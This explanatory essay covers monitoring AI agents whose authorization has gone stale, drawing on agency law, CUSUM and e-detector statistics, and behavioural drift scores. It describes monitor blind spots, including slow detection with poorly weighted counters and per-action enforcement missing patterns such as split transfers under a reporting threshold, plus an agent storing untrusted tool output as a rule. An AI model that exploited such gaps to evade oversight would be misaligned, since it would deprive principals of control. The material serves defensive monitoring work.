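# Detecting when an AI agent's authorization no longer fits its circumstances

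## How an agent's authorization goes out of date

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or organization, called its principal, without a person approving each step. It might answer customers, edit files or move money. An authorization, or grant, is the set of permissions, limits and instructions that the principal gives the agent at a particular time. The agent then works under that grant for weeks or months, during which the agent, the world around it and the principal's wishes may all change.

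An authorization that was appropriate when granted can come to permit actions the principal would no longer allow, or forbid actions the principal would now permit. Statisticians have been developing methods for detecting changes in a stream of data since the quality-control charts of the 1920s. Whether such methods could warn a principal before an outdated authorization does much harm depends a good deal on what has changed.

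### Why principals fix a grant in advance

A written grant of authorization is mostly a list of permissions and their limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission name the resource, the operation, bounds on the values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and any approval it needs. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which starts from the case of an account holder giving software access to an account, says the user should also know which data fields the agent sees and which actions need separate confirmation.

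*Provable Authority* (2026) gives a worked example of such a list. Jane, who acts for the firm Acme, lets an agent pay approved vendors in one currency, under limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent may not delegate further, and payments above certain thresholds require a biometric check. When the agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, it can only propose the payment. Jane and a second person must both approve that exact transaction. Her approval covers only that payment and does not change the standing grant.

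Each figure in a grant like Jane's reflects a judgement somebody made on a particular day, such as how reliable the agent seemed or how large a loss the firm could absorb. The principal has to make these judgements in advance because the software needs a limit to check when it makes a payment, and nobody may be available then. Asking the principal about each decision would give up most of the labour the agent saves, and it would also work badly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, who expected people to click through constant requests for consent out of habit, as they learned to do with cookie banners. The experts also complained that existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event, although the same authorization may carry different weight from one day to the next.

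The principal also cannot grant in advance exactly what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a consultation draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked industry how to hold an agent to the least privilege it requires when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. It also asked whether authorization policies can change as the agent's context does.

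Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $100 without review and sends larger ones to staff. Amazon Web Services has launched agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). At the start, the shop's staff audited a sample of the agent's refunds and found that 5% should not have been paid. That figure leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refused, because the staff checked only refunds it had paid. Each wrong refund loses the shop at most $100, so errors cost it at most $5 per refund on average. The shop estimated that having a person check every refund would cost more than that, so the $100 limit was sensible on those facts.

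### Four things that can change

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for what happens when authority that was once valid becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The causes it lists include finished tasks, new instructions from the user and corrupted context. Because these causes differ, a monitor that catches one may miss another, so it helps to distinguish changes in the agent, in its surroundings, in the phase of its task and in what the principal wants.

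An agent can change even if its model stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines the agent as the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and means of delegating, because any of these can alter what it does next. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failed test stores untrusted output from a tool as a rule for later use. From then on, the session's permissions belong to an agent that the user never evaluated. In the shop, the software supplier might swap in a model that gives in more readily to insistent customers. Or the agent might note in its memory that a refund ended one angry exchange well, and treat every angry customer the same way afterwards. In both cases, the staff measured their 5% before the agent changed.

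The agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. Fraudsters discover that a generated photograph of a broken vase can get them a $90 refund, and they share the trick. The shop opens in a second country, where carriers lose more parcels and customers complain in another language. The auditors' figure was accurate for last spring's customers, but the shop now has different customers.

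A change in the phase of the task is easier to overlook, because the agent and its surroundings may not have changed. Zhang and Zhang point to a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to pushing its work to a remote copy of the code. The agent is the same, but its next action affects a system outside the local one. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives a smaller-scale example, in which a coding agent has to copy a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test, gets access to the second file for the step that needs it, and loses that access when the step is over. The extra access is justified only during that step and would be stale afterward. Suppose, in the shop's case, that a product launch goes badly and the owners let the agent refund those orders without waiting for the goods to come back. Once the agent has settled the last of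 them, the permission has no purpose, but it remains in the settings and the agent can still use it.

An authorization can also go out of date because the principal's wishes change. Suppose cash runs short, and the shop's owners decide they would rather lose a customer than pay a doubtful claim. The agent, the customers and the task are unchanged, but some refunds that were right in May are wrong in June. If the owners tell the agent, the new instruction solves the problem. The hard case is when they don't, perhaps because nobody remembers that the old instruction is still in force, or because the change of mind shows only in how they run the rest of the business. Zhang and Zhang deliberately leave this case out of their scheme, which does not try to infer what a user wants but has not expressed. That limit is reasonable for a security model, but it excludes the case that matters most for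 judging whether a principal still endorses a grant.

These changes are connected in practice. For example, a wave of fraud may well make the owners stricter. There is little evidence on how often any of these changes happens in deployed systems; Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and make no claim about frequency.

A stale grant can be too loose or too tight. If forged photographs push the shop's error rate from 5% to 15%, wrong refunds may cost it up to $15 per refund issued instead of $5. Checking by hand may then be cheaper, which would make the limit too loose. If prices rise until the shop's ordinary order costs $130, the limit is too tight, because staff now handle refunds that the shop meant to leave to the agent and customers wait days for their money. The limit would also be too tight if the agent improved so much that the shop would trust it with $300. Zhang and Zhang note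 more generally that the authority a task needs may rise or fall. For instance, replacing a local testing tool with one that reports to a remote service raises it, and replacing a networked check with a local one lowers it. They add that a narrow grant that never changes will eventually either block useful work or bring back the frequent confirmation requests it was supposed to spare the user.

Wrong refunds are easier to detect than a limit that has become too tight. An audit of refunds will find the wrong ones, but a monitor watching for bad refunds won't detect the delays and staff costs that an overly tight limit causes.

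### When authority ends in the law of agency

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers, estate agents and shop clerks, dealt with this problem long before software agents existed. The standard American summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose text appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes the act. An instruction from last year therefore counts only to the extent that it still supports a reasonable belief when the agent acts.

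Authority can end because the two sides agreed that it would, or because the principal revokes it, which takes effect when the agent has notice. Under Section 3.09(2), authority also ends, even if nobody sends a message, when circumstances arise that should lead a reasonable agent to conclude that "the principal no longer would assent" to further action in the principal's name. The textbook example is an agent with orders to buy silver who finds that the price has doubled overnight. The outbreak of a war may have the same effect if the principal, knowing of it, would not want the agent to carry on.

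This rule states the monitoring problem more exactly than most technical descriptions do. It concerns what the agent *should* conclude, from evidence that could come to its attention, about whether the principal still assents. An agent that fails to notice the silver price is therefore no better placed than one that notices and buys anyway. Even a large change in the data matters only so far as it bears on the principal's assent. The doubled price probably ends the authority to buy if the principal is a speculator who thought silver was cheap, but it may not if the principal is a manufacturer with a contract to fill by Friday. A price monitor would raise the same alarm for both, so the agent has to know something about why the principal wanted silver.

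Legal scholar Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, argues in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) that an agent's duty of loyalty extends to how it interprets instructions. In her view, the agent should read an instruction as the principal would want it read, given what the agent knows when acting, and may not insist on a literal reading that suits its own interests. Read literally, the shop's instruction allows ten refunds of $90 to one customer in an afternoon, but a loyal clerk would stop well before the tenth.

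An agent may infer from circumstances that its authority has ended, but under section 3.01 of the American Law Institute's text, only a word or sign from the principal can create authority. Evidence that a limit has become too loose can therefore justify the agent in holding back, but evidence that it has become too tight justifies only a request to change it. The refund agent, for example, can ask for a limit above $100 but cannot raise the limit itself, however good its record.

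The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so it does not directly govern software, but it is used here to describe what a principal would want from any delegate. The end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has the principal's backing. A customer to whom a clerk promised a refund may be able to hold the shop to it, even if the clerk should have known to stop. Timing therefore matters, because an alarm the next morning does not recover money the shop has already paid out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that the standard computer-science picture of an agent includes only the agent and its user or programmer, and leaves out third parties such as the customer.

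### What a monitor can see

The refund agent's monitor has records of the requests, what the agent did with them, and occasional judgements of whether it acted correctly, but it cannot observe causes directly. Drift is the general term for a change over time, sudden or gradual, in the process that produces such data or in how people should judge the outcomes.

An input shift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, is a change in the cases the agent meets, such as when more of the shop's requests concern winter boots in November. Concept drift is a change in the right verdict for the same case. If the shop stops taking back opened headphones, for example, a request that deserved a refund last month now deserves a refusal. The forged photographs bring both kinds of change. Complaints about broken vases become more common, which is an input shift. A photograph with two lines of complaint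 also becomes poor evidence of a broken vase, so the right verdict on an identical-looking request changes, which is concept drift. A new version of the agent's model may involve neither and change only the agent's decisions.

A shift is harmful if it raises the agent's expected loss by more than a tolerance the principal has stated, and benign otherwise. If the agent handles boots as well as it handled sandals, the November shift is benign, however clearly it shows in the data. If it handles boots less well and its error rate rises from 5% to 6%, whether the shift is harmful depends on how much extra loss the owners said they would accept. The owners have to choose that limit themselves, because it can't be derived statistically.

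To find out whether losses have risen, someone has to check whether individual decisions were right. Each of these judgments is called a label. For example, an employee might reopen a file and decide that the refund should not have gone out. Labeling takes staff time, so the shop labels only a fraction of decisions, called the audit rate. Labels also depend on the auditor's standard, so an employee who has not heard about the headphones will keep marking those refunds correct.

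A false alarm is an alarm that a monitor raises when nothing has changed. An alarm over the winter boots is not false in this sense, because the requests did shift. Staff still have to investigate alarms on benign shifts, but it makes sense to count them separately. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm, and it depends on whether one counts all refunds or only audited ones. If the shop audits one refund in fifty, a monitor that needs 100 labels to detect a change will let about 5,000 refunds through first. The shop can make its monitor react faster, but this usually causes more false alarms.

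People who work on this problem disagree about what should prompt a principal to review a grant. Some would treat any departure from the reference period, the stretch of data that the principal accepts as normal, as a reason for review. Others would raise an alarm only when there is evidence that losses have risen beyond the tolerance. Others would write conditions and an end date into the grant, so that it lapses when a condition fails or the date arrives. Still others would have the agent check back with the principal. These approaches differ in whether the warning comes before much of the harm, how many warnings are false, and what happens when the owners change their minds but the agent, the customers and the task stay the same.

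## The case for change-point detectors

A change-point is the moment when the process producing some data changes. For a simple stream of data, such as a list of audited refunds marked right or wrong, statisticians know the shortest delay in which any monitor can detect a change-point at a given rate of false alarms. They also have a rule that achieves this delay and fits in one column of a spreadsheet. A principal who uses the rule can estimate, before the agent starts work, how late a warning will come and how much the delay will cost.

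In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that alarms of this kind should become a central tool for monitoring deployed language models. The operator would choose a score for each completed interaction, such as whether a person had to correct the answer, and estimate how that score behaves in normal operation. The operator would then apply a rule that detects persistent departures from that behavior. An alarm might lead the operator to audit the system, hand its work to people or suspend one feature. The article is an invited discussion with no experiments, so its argument rests on detection theory and on how well the theory's conditions fit an agent's work.

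Change-point detectors suit the shop's refund agent fairly well. When the shop set its $100 limit, 5% of the refunds the agent paid were wrong. Suppose that forged photographs now push that figure to 25%, and that staff audit refunds and mark each one right or wrong. The shop wants to find out soon after the rise without having to investigate an alarm every week.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

Users of the quality-control charts of the 1920s judged each new observation by itself. This works for detecting a large, abrupt change, but if an agent has always gotten one refund in twenty wrong, a single wrong refund is weak evidence that something has changed. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

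Each refund adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the total. This ratio is the probability of the result if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. For a wrong refund the ratio is 0.25/0.05, or 5, and for a right one it is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. The ratios of independent refunds multiply, so their logarithms add. A wrong refund adds ln 5, about +1.61, and a right one adds ln 0.79, about −0.24.

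If the staff suspected that the fraud began on one particular date, they could add up the scores since that date and treat a high total as evidence. They don't know the date, so CUSUM uses the highest total over all possible starting dates. The staff can update that highest total from its previous value without recomputing the others:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + score of refund n), with S_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when S_n reaches a threshold, h. A search over many starting dates will turn up a fairly high total by chance, so h has to be higher than it would be for a single date chosen in advance, or it may allow too many false alarms. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) makes this point about change-point methods in general.

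Suppose the next seven audited refunds are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. The total stays at 0 for the first two, rises to 1.61, falls to 1.37 and 1.14, and then rises to 2.75 and 4.36. Nineteen right refunds in a row would bring it back to zero. The total keeps returning to zero at an error rate of 5%, where the average score is about −0.14 per refund, but climbs at 25%, where the average is about +0.225.

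The floor at zero prevents a long good record from offsetting later errors. Without it, 10,000 audits at the old error rate would leave the total at around −1,440. After the fraud began, the total would need about 6,400 more audits to return to its starting value.

### The shortest possible delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Statisticians measure the first effect by the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes, and the second by the detection delay after a change.

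The figure of 0.225 has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of the data after the change:

KL = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ 0.225.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula intuitively. Each observation after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and a detector with a given ARL must collect about ln(ARL) units before it stops, so the shortest possible delay is about ln(ARL)/KL. The logarithm appears because, while nothing has changed, the sum of the scores from any one starting date has at most an e^−h chance of ever reaching h. For an ARL of 160,000, ln(ARL) is about 12, and the formula gives a delay of 53 audited refunds.

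It took several decades to establish how good Page's rule is. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated detection as an optimal stopping problem and proposed simple rules that come as close as possible to the best delay when the ARL is large. Lorden's pessimistic measure of delay assumes the worst possible moment for the change and the least helpful data beforehand, which for CUSUM means that the total is zero when the change happens. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal, which earlier work had shown only in the limit. According to *Average Run Length to False Alarm*, Ritov strengthened the result in 1990. All these proofs assume that the designer knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change.

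The formula leaves out a constant, but *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the refund example, in which failures rise from 5% to 25%. It uses scores of +7 and −1, which have nearly the same ratio as +1.61 and −0.24. The delay is 41 audited decisions at an ARL of about 160,000 and 54 at an ARL of about 3 million. The formula gives 53 and 66, which are both about twelve too high because a threshold somewhat below ln(ARL) is enough, but it predicts the difference between the two delays correctly. Those thirteen extra audits make false alarms almost nineteen times rarer. The best argument for these detectors is that a principal can get a very low false-alarm rate with a small extra delay.

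Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum delay when the score is poor. Itkin tried to detect the token at which a language model starts to make things up, using 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained at least one invention. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, but it missed more than two-thirds of all cases, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin traces much of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measured features. The refund monitor avoids this problem because an auditor's verdict is right or wrong and its score follows from two error rates, but it does depend on the auditor's verdict being correct.

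### Ways to limit false alarms

An ARL of 160,000 means that false alarms come 160,000 audits apart on average. They come at nearly random times, so the chance of at least one in n audits is about 1 − e^(−n/ARL). If the shop audits 100 refunds a day, 160,000 audits take more than four years, but there is about a 20% chance of a false alarm in the first year. A company with hundreds of such agents would have to investigate hundreds of times as many false alarms.

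A principal who finds an average run length (ARL) too vague can instead limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed horizon. For a grant that expires after 90 days, or 9,000 audits at the shop's pace, a 1% chance of any false alarm requires an ARL of about 900,000. By the formula above, the detection delay is then only about eight audits longer than at an ARL of 160,000. The two criteria are easy to confuse. Itkin's texts are about 120 tokens long, so a limit of one false alarm per 100 texts is roughly 120 times stricter than a limit of one per 100 tokens.

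Some monitors run indefinitely, and their users want to limit false alarms in any given week or month. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability of a false alarm within a moving window. The method simulates many stretches of data in which nothing changes, records the most extreme result in each window, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of those results exceeds it. In the paper's simulations, testing every day at the 5% level produced too many false alarms over fourteen days. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, was too strict because tests on successive days share most of their data. Martin and colleagues also applied the method to smartphone data from 41 adolescents and young adults in a study of unstable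 moods, accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm in any seven days. That rate would be far too high for an alarm that shuts down a shop's refunds, but it may be reasonable for one that prompts a phone call.

The strictest criterion limits the probability of even one false alarm over the whole life of the stream. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a simple detector that meets it. The detector keeps a range of plausible values for the quantity of interest, such as the error rate, and raises an alarm when a later range no longer overlaps an earlier one. Each range uses all the data since the start, so a long good record dilutes new errors. After a long record, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the record's length. The delay would be about twice as long for an agent that has behaved well for four years as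 for one that has behaved well for one. The paper's main method adds ranges computed backwards from the present. It gives up the lifetime guarantee in exchange for a lower bound on the average run length (ARL) and an upper bound on the average delay.

For an agent meant to run indefinitely, the lifetime criterion weakens the monitor just as people come to rely on the agent. A fixed horizon works better for a grant with an end date, as does an average run length (ARL) or a moving window for an open-ended grant.

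### What badly chosen weights cost

CUSUM is optimal only when its scores fit the change. Itkin shows that with any other score, the delay is about ln(ARL)/I, where I measures how much of the available evidence the score uses. I cannot exceed KL, and it equals KL only when the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to scaling and an added constant. The formula requires the score to rise on average after the change, and at least one ordinary rule does not meet this condition.

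An agent built on a language model can store the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it when a similar question comes up, but the stored answer goes stale when the facts behind it change. Systems such as ExpeL and ACE decide whether to keep a stored item by counting its successes and failures with equal weight. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a counter, if it cannot fall below zero, is exactly a CUSUM for some change in the failure rate, though often not one that anyone would have chosen to detect. For example, if the normal failure rate is 5%, a counter that adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success is the ideal detector of a jump in that rate to 95%.

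Their theorem relates the delay to the total's average direction after the change. If the total rises on average, it climbs steadily to the threshold, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. If it neither rises nor falls on average, it wanders, and the delay grows with the square of the logarithm. If it still falls on average, it can reach the threshold only through an unlikely run of observations, much as in a false alarm, and the delay grows as a power of the ARL.

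The refund example falls into the last case. At an error rate of 25%, equal weights change the total by 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, per audit. Errors have become five times as common, yet the total still tends to fall. The delay then grows roughly as the ARL to the power 0.373. These are the results from Zhou and colleagues' exact calculations, in audited decisions:

| Score for a wrong / right refund | Delay at an ARL of about 160,000 | Delay at an ARL of about 3 million |
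|---|---:|---:|
| +7 / −1 | 41 | 54 |
| +1 / −1 | 232 | 716 |

Equal weights need 5.7 times as many audits as the better rule in the first column and 13 times as many in the second. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would make equal weights much slower but the better rule only slightly slower.

Testers can easily miss this fault if they try the monitor only on large jumps in the error rate, because it detects those quickly. With the same equal weights and threshold as in the first column, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a delay of about 7 audits when the error rate jumps to 75%, and 20 when it jumps to 50%.

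Counters without a floor do worse still, because they bank credit while all is well. For a rise from 5% to 25%, Zhou and colleagues calculate that such a counter has at least a 50% chance of *never* removing a stale item under ACE's rule, and at least 89% under ExpeL's. They also replayed 156 cases in which a stored item had gone stale, using recorded answers from five language models to questions about edited facts. When the stream ended, the two counters still had 50% and 47% of the stale items in service, and a detector with likelihood-ratio weights had 2%. Software checked every audited answer exactly, which an auditor of refunds can't match, and the stale items in these tests failed most of the time, so the comparison doesn't depend on subtle changes. (The paper also derives how much evidence a replacement needs before anyone should trust it, which bears more on renewing a grant than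 on detecting that it has gone out of date.)

Even likelihood-ratio weights can fail if they are tuned to too large a change. Scores of +1.61 and −0.24 suit a rise to 25%, but their total drifts downwards at any error rate below about 13%. If wrong refunds rose from 5% to 10%, the total would still drift downwards, as the equal-weight counter's would. Zhou and colleagues show that a designer who knows only a range for the new error rate should tune the detector to the lower end. To a first approximation, this gives the best worst-case delay over the range, and the detector catches larger changes sooner than smaller ones. For the shop, the sensible lower end is the smallest rise the owners would want to hear about, which they have to decide anyway when they set a tolerance.

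### When nobody knows the distributions

In many applications the designer can't state the distribution after the change, or even the one before it. Machine-learning researchers have long used detectors that require less information. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far each observation exceeds the running average, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a classifier's error rate. It issues a warning when the rate rises about two standard deviations above its lowest recorded level and declares drift at three. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent values and compares its older part with its newer part at many possible dividing points. When the two averages differ by more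 than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older data.

These detectors appear in many comparisons, and they did badly in a recent one. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, October 2026) reports tests on records from Alibaba's data centres, in which a program forecast the load on the machines and a detector monitored the forecast errors to trigger updates to the program. The tests included four kinds of artificial drift, one of them a sudden 1.5-fold change of scale. ADWIN and DDM did not fire in any scenario on either of two data sets, and Page–Hinkley fired between zero and five times per scenario. In the worst scenario, the average forecast error was 0.129 without updates and 0.026 when the paper's own detector triggered them.

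The setting explains much of this. Forecast errors are continuous, while DDM takes right-or-wrong verdicts and ADWIN takes values between 0 and 1. Miao and colleagues did rescale the errors for ADWIN, but on one data set the drift raised them by only about 5%, which was within ADWIN's tolerance, and each test lasted only 301 steps. They also judged the detectors by forecast accuracy after updating and didn't measure false alarms against delay. On that same data set, updating the program every fifth step without a detector was about as accurate under sudden drift as using their new detector. The comparison is a good reason to give a detector only the kind of data it was built for, and it casts little doubt on a detector that looks for wrong refunds in a column of audit verdicts.

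What a detector records limits which changes it can detect. Song proves that if the recorded summary of the data has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on that summary can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms. One of Song's examples is a study that used Bluetooth to record which of 96 people were near one another on each of 232 days. A daily count of the pairs in contact would miss a complete reshuffling of who met whom if the number of pairs stayed the same. In the shop, a record of only whether each refund was right or wrong would miss an increase in the typical wrong refund from $20 to $90 if 5% of refunds were still wrong.

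To catch that, the staff could record the dollars lost on each audited refund, zero for a correct refund and at most $100 for a wrong one. No simple formula describes how these losses vary, so the shop can't write down a likelihood ratio. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) offers a method that doesn't need one. The shop has to assume only that no loss exceeds $100 and that the average loss stays below some limit while all is well. In the example, the average rises from about $1 per refund to about $4.50, so the shop can set the limit between them, at $2.

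The method works like a series of bets. At each audited refund, a new imaginary gambler arrives with one dollar and starts betting that losses average more than $2. While the shop's statement holds, the bets are at best fair, so after n refunds the n gamblers together should hold no more than n dollars on average. Shin and colleagues call a running total M with this property an e-detector. In symbols, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping rule τ. If the monitor alarms when M reaches 160,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 160,000 audits. This holds even if refunds aren't independent of one another, and the shop can set the threshold without simulations or a long history.

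Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the point difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. They took an average of −1 or lower as normal and looked for a rise above +1, assuming only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team in 2014. One retrospective example is weak evidence of typical performance, but Shin and colleagues also prove that the delay is close to the best possible for several broad families of distributions. The user still has to define what is normal. The shop would base its $2 on its own audits, and if those were wrong, the guarantee would apply to the wrong baseline.

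### What the shop loses before the alarm

The shop can convert the delay directly into a loss. Between the rise in errors and the alarm, each refund is 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong than before. If staff audit every refund, 41 audits at that excess rate mean about 8 extra wrong refunds, which cost at most about $820. If they audit one refund in ten, 410 refunds go out before the alarm, with about 82 extra wrong ones among them, and the loss may reach $8,200. At one in fifty, it may reach $41,000. In general,

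extra wrong refunds ≈ (new error rate − old error rate) × audits needed ÷ audit rate.

With equal weights, the same calculation gives about 46 extra wrong refunds under full auditing and about 464 at one in ten.

According to the formula, doubling the audit rate halves the loss, but accepting many more false alarms barely reduces it. Cutting the ARL from 3 million to 160,000 brings the alarm 13 audits sooner, which prevents fewer than three wrong refunds if staff audit everything. A shop that wants earlier warnings should therefore raise its audit rate before it lowers the threshold.

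Small changes can lead to more wrong refunds in total than large ones because they take so long to detect. If errors rise from 5% to 10%, KL is only about 0.021, and by the approximate formula even a detector tuned to that change needs about 580 audits to detect it at an ARL of 160,000. Under full auditing, that means 29 extra wrong refunds, compared with about 11 by the same formula for a rise to 25%. For small rises, halving the increase cuts the evidence from each audit to roughly a quarter but only halves the average loss per refund. However, the shop has much longer to notice the smaller change in other ways, and the owners may consider a 10% error rate tolerable.

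A broader guarantee applies when the size of the change is not known in advance. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyzes a monitor that averages over many possible failure rates. It proves that, if an alarm permanently stops the agent, this monitor can limit the number of failures beyond those expected at the reference rate to roughly the square root of the planned number of decisions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

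## The case for monitoring the agent's own behaviour

A detector that works from audits has data only on the refunds that staff check. The agent's log covers every refund and shows which records the agent looked up, how much it paid and when it passed a case to staff. A monitor that reads the log doesn't need labelled decisions, so it can flag a change in the agent's behaviour before anyone has judged a decision wrong.

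Suppose the refund agent has been looking up the carrier's tracking record before 80% of its refunds. The supplier swaps in a new model, and the figure falls to 40%. No rule requires the lookup, so the agent hasn't broken one. A CUSUM detector tuned to that drop would need about 31 refunds to raise an alarm at an average run length of 160,000, according to the approximate formula for the shortest delay. A monitor that relies on auditing one refund in fifty would let about 2,050 refunds through before it detected a rise in errors from 5% to 25%. The 31 would rise to about 42 if both monitors raised the same number of false alarms per month. But we can't tell from the log whether fewer lookups lead to more wrong refunds, and the case for watching behaviour depends on some link of that kind.

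*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that watching a system's behaviour reveals changes in it more directly than watching its inputs, as drift monitors have traditionally done. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, add that checking permissions one action at a time misses patterns across actions. One transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold. They conclude that an agent can stay fully authorized and still become unsafe. They provide a framework and a software library, and leave quantitative testing to later work.

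### What a record without violations leaves out

Fernandez (2026) states this argument mathematically in *From Admission to Invariants*. A trace is a sequence of an agent's actions, such as tool calls and delegations to other agents. The constraints, the initial context and the chain of delegation together fix the set of acceptable traces, A₀, when the principal admits the agent. Whether a trace belongs to A₀ depends on the whole sequence, for example the share of risky tools in it or how many times agents have passed a task on.

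Enforcement software instead checks each action against fixed rules and produces a signal, g, which is 1 if the trace contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Fernandez assumes that the software checks actions only one at a time and doesn't use A₀. Under this assumption, by the paper's non-identifiability theorem, nobody can work out from g alone whether a trace is in A₀.

The proof needs one acceptable trace and one unacceptable trace, neither containing a violation. For example, if A₀ requires at least 60% of actions to use safe tools, a trace with 72% is acceptable and one with 26% is not. If neither trace includes a forbidden action, g is 0 for both. Any test that takes only g as its input gives both traces the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Fernandez shows that an unacceptable trace without a violation exists by taking any unacceptable trace and replacing each forbidden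 action with a safe one.

Most of this result follows from the definitions, since A₀ depends on the whole trace and g is assumed not to. Fernandez anticipates the objection that any yes-or-no signal loses information, and replies that the theorem covers every rule set of this type, however sophisticated. That is true, but only because the assumption excludes rules that look at several actions together. Fernandez holds that every practical enforcement system satisfies this assumption, but a daily spending cap does not, because it adds up many payments.

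The theorem's conditions are also too weak, because they require only that A₀ contain some traces but not all. A principal who accepts every trace without a forbidden action meets that requirement, and g then identifies A₀ perfectly. The replacement step can also fail. A trace with half safe and half forbidden actions falls short of 60%, but the replacement makes it entirely safe and therefore acceptable. The theorem needs the further premise that some trace without violations is unacceptable, but adding it leaves little to prove.

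An agent can stay within its permissions and still work differently from how it did when the principal approved it. The principal can check for such a change by comparing the log of permitted actions with a record of how the agent behaved at the start, if someone kept one.

### Fernandez's deviation score

Fernandez's own monitor keeps such a record, a snapshot of the agent's first 50 steps that never changes afterwards. It compares later behaviour with the snapshot by means of a weighted score:

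deviation = 0.40 × tool shift + 0.35 × tool risk + 0.25 × depth shift.

The tool shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current mix of tools and the original one, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The depth shift measures how far the average depth of delegation has moved from its starting value, with a maximum of 1. Tool risk is the average of risk ratings that the designer gives each tool in advance. Because it measures a level rather than a change, even a perfectly steady agent has a score above zero.

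In the main example, a simulated agent took 300 steps using six tools: two safe, two of moderate risk (one writes data and the other sends it), and two risky. Safe tools fell from 72% of the first 50 steps to 26% of the last 50, while moderate-risk tools rose from 20% to 70%. The score rose from 0.154 to 0.217. The enforcement software recorded no violation, and could not have, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six available to the agent and the agent's delegation depth stayed at 1, against a limit of 10. The example therefore illustrates the theorem but provides no evidence of how often real drift escapes enforcement.

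Fernandez ran two more scenarios, one in which delegation grew deeper and one in which a change of context moved the agent towards riskier tools. In all three scenarios, the drift began at step 50 and the alarm threshold was 0.20. For comparison, a baseline detector measured how far the agent's last 30 steps had moved from its accumulated history.

| What drifted | Alarm at step | Steps after drift began | Final deviation score | Final baseline score |
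|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool mix | 256 | 206 | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| Depth of delegation | 130 | 80 | 0.389 | 0.201 |
| Context | 258 | 208 | 0.213 | 0.295 |

The paper's abstract gives 258 steps as the longest delay after the onset of drift, but that figure is measured from the start of the run. Delays measured from the onset are still long. In the tool-mix scenario, the alarm came after about four-fifths of the drift period. When Fernandez spread the drift over 1,000 steps, the proportion was nearly the same, with the alarm at step 794. The score detected deeper delegation much sooner, and the baseline did not measure depth.

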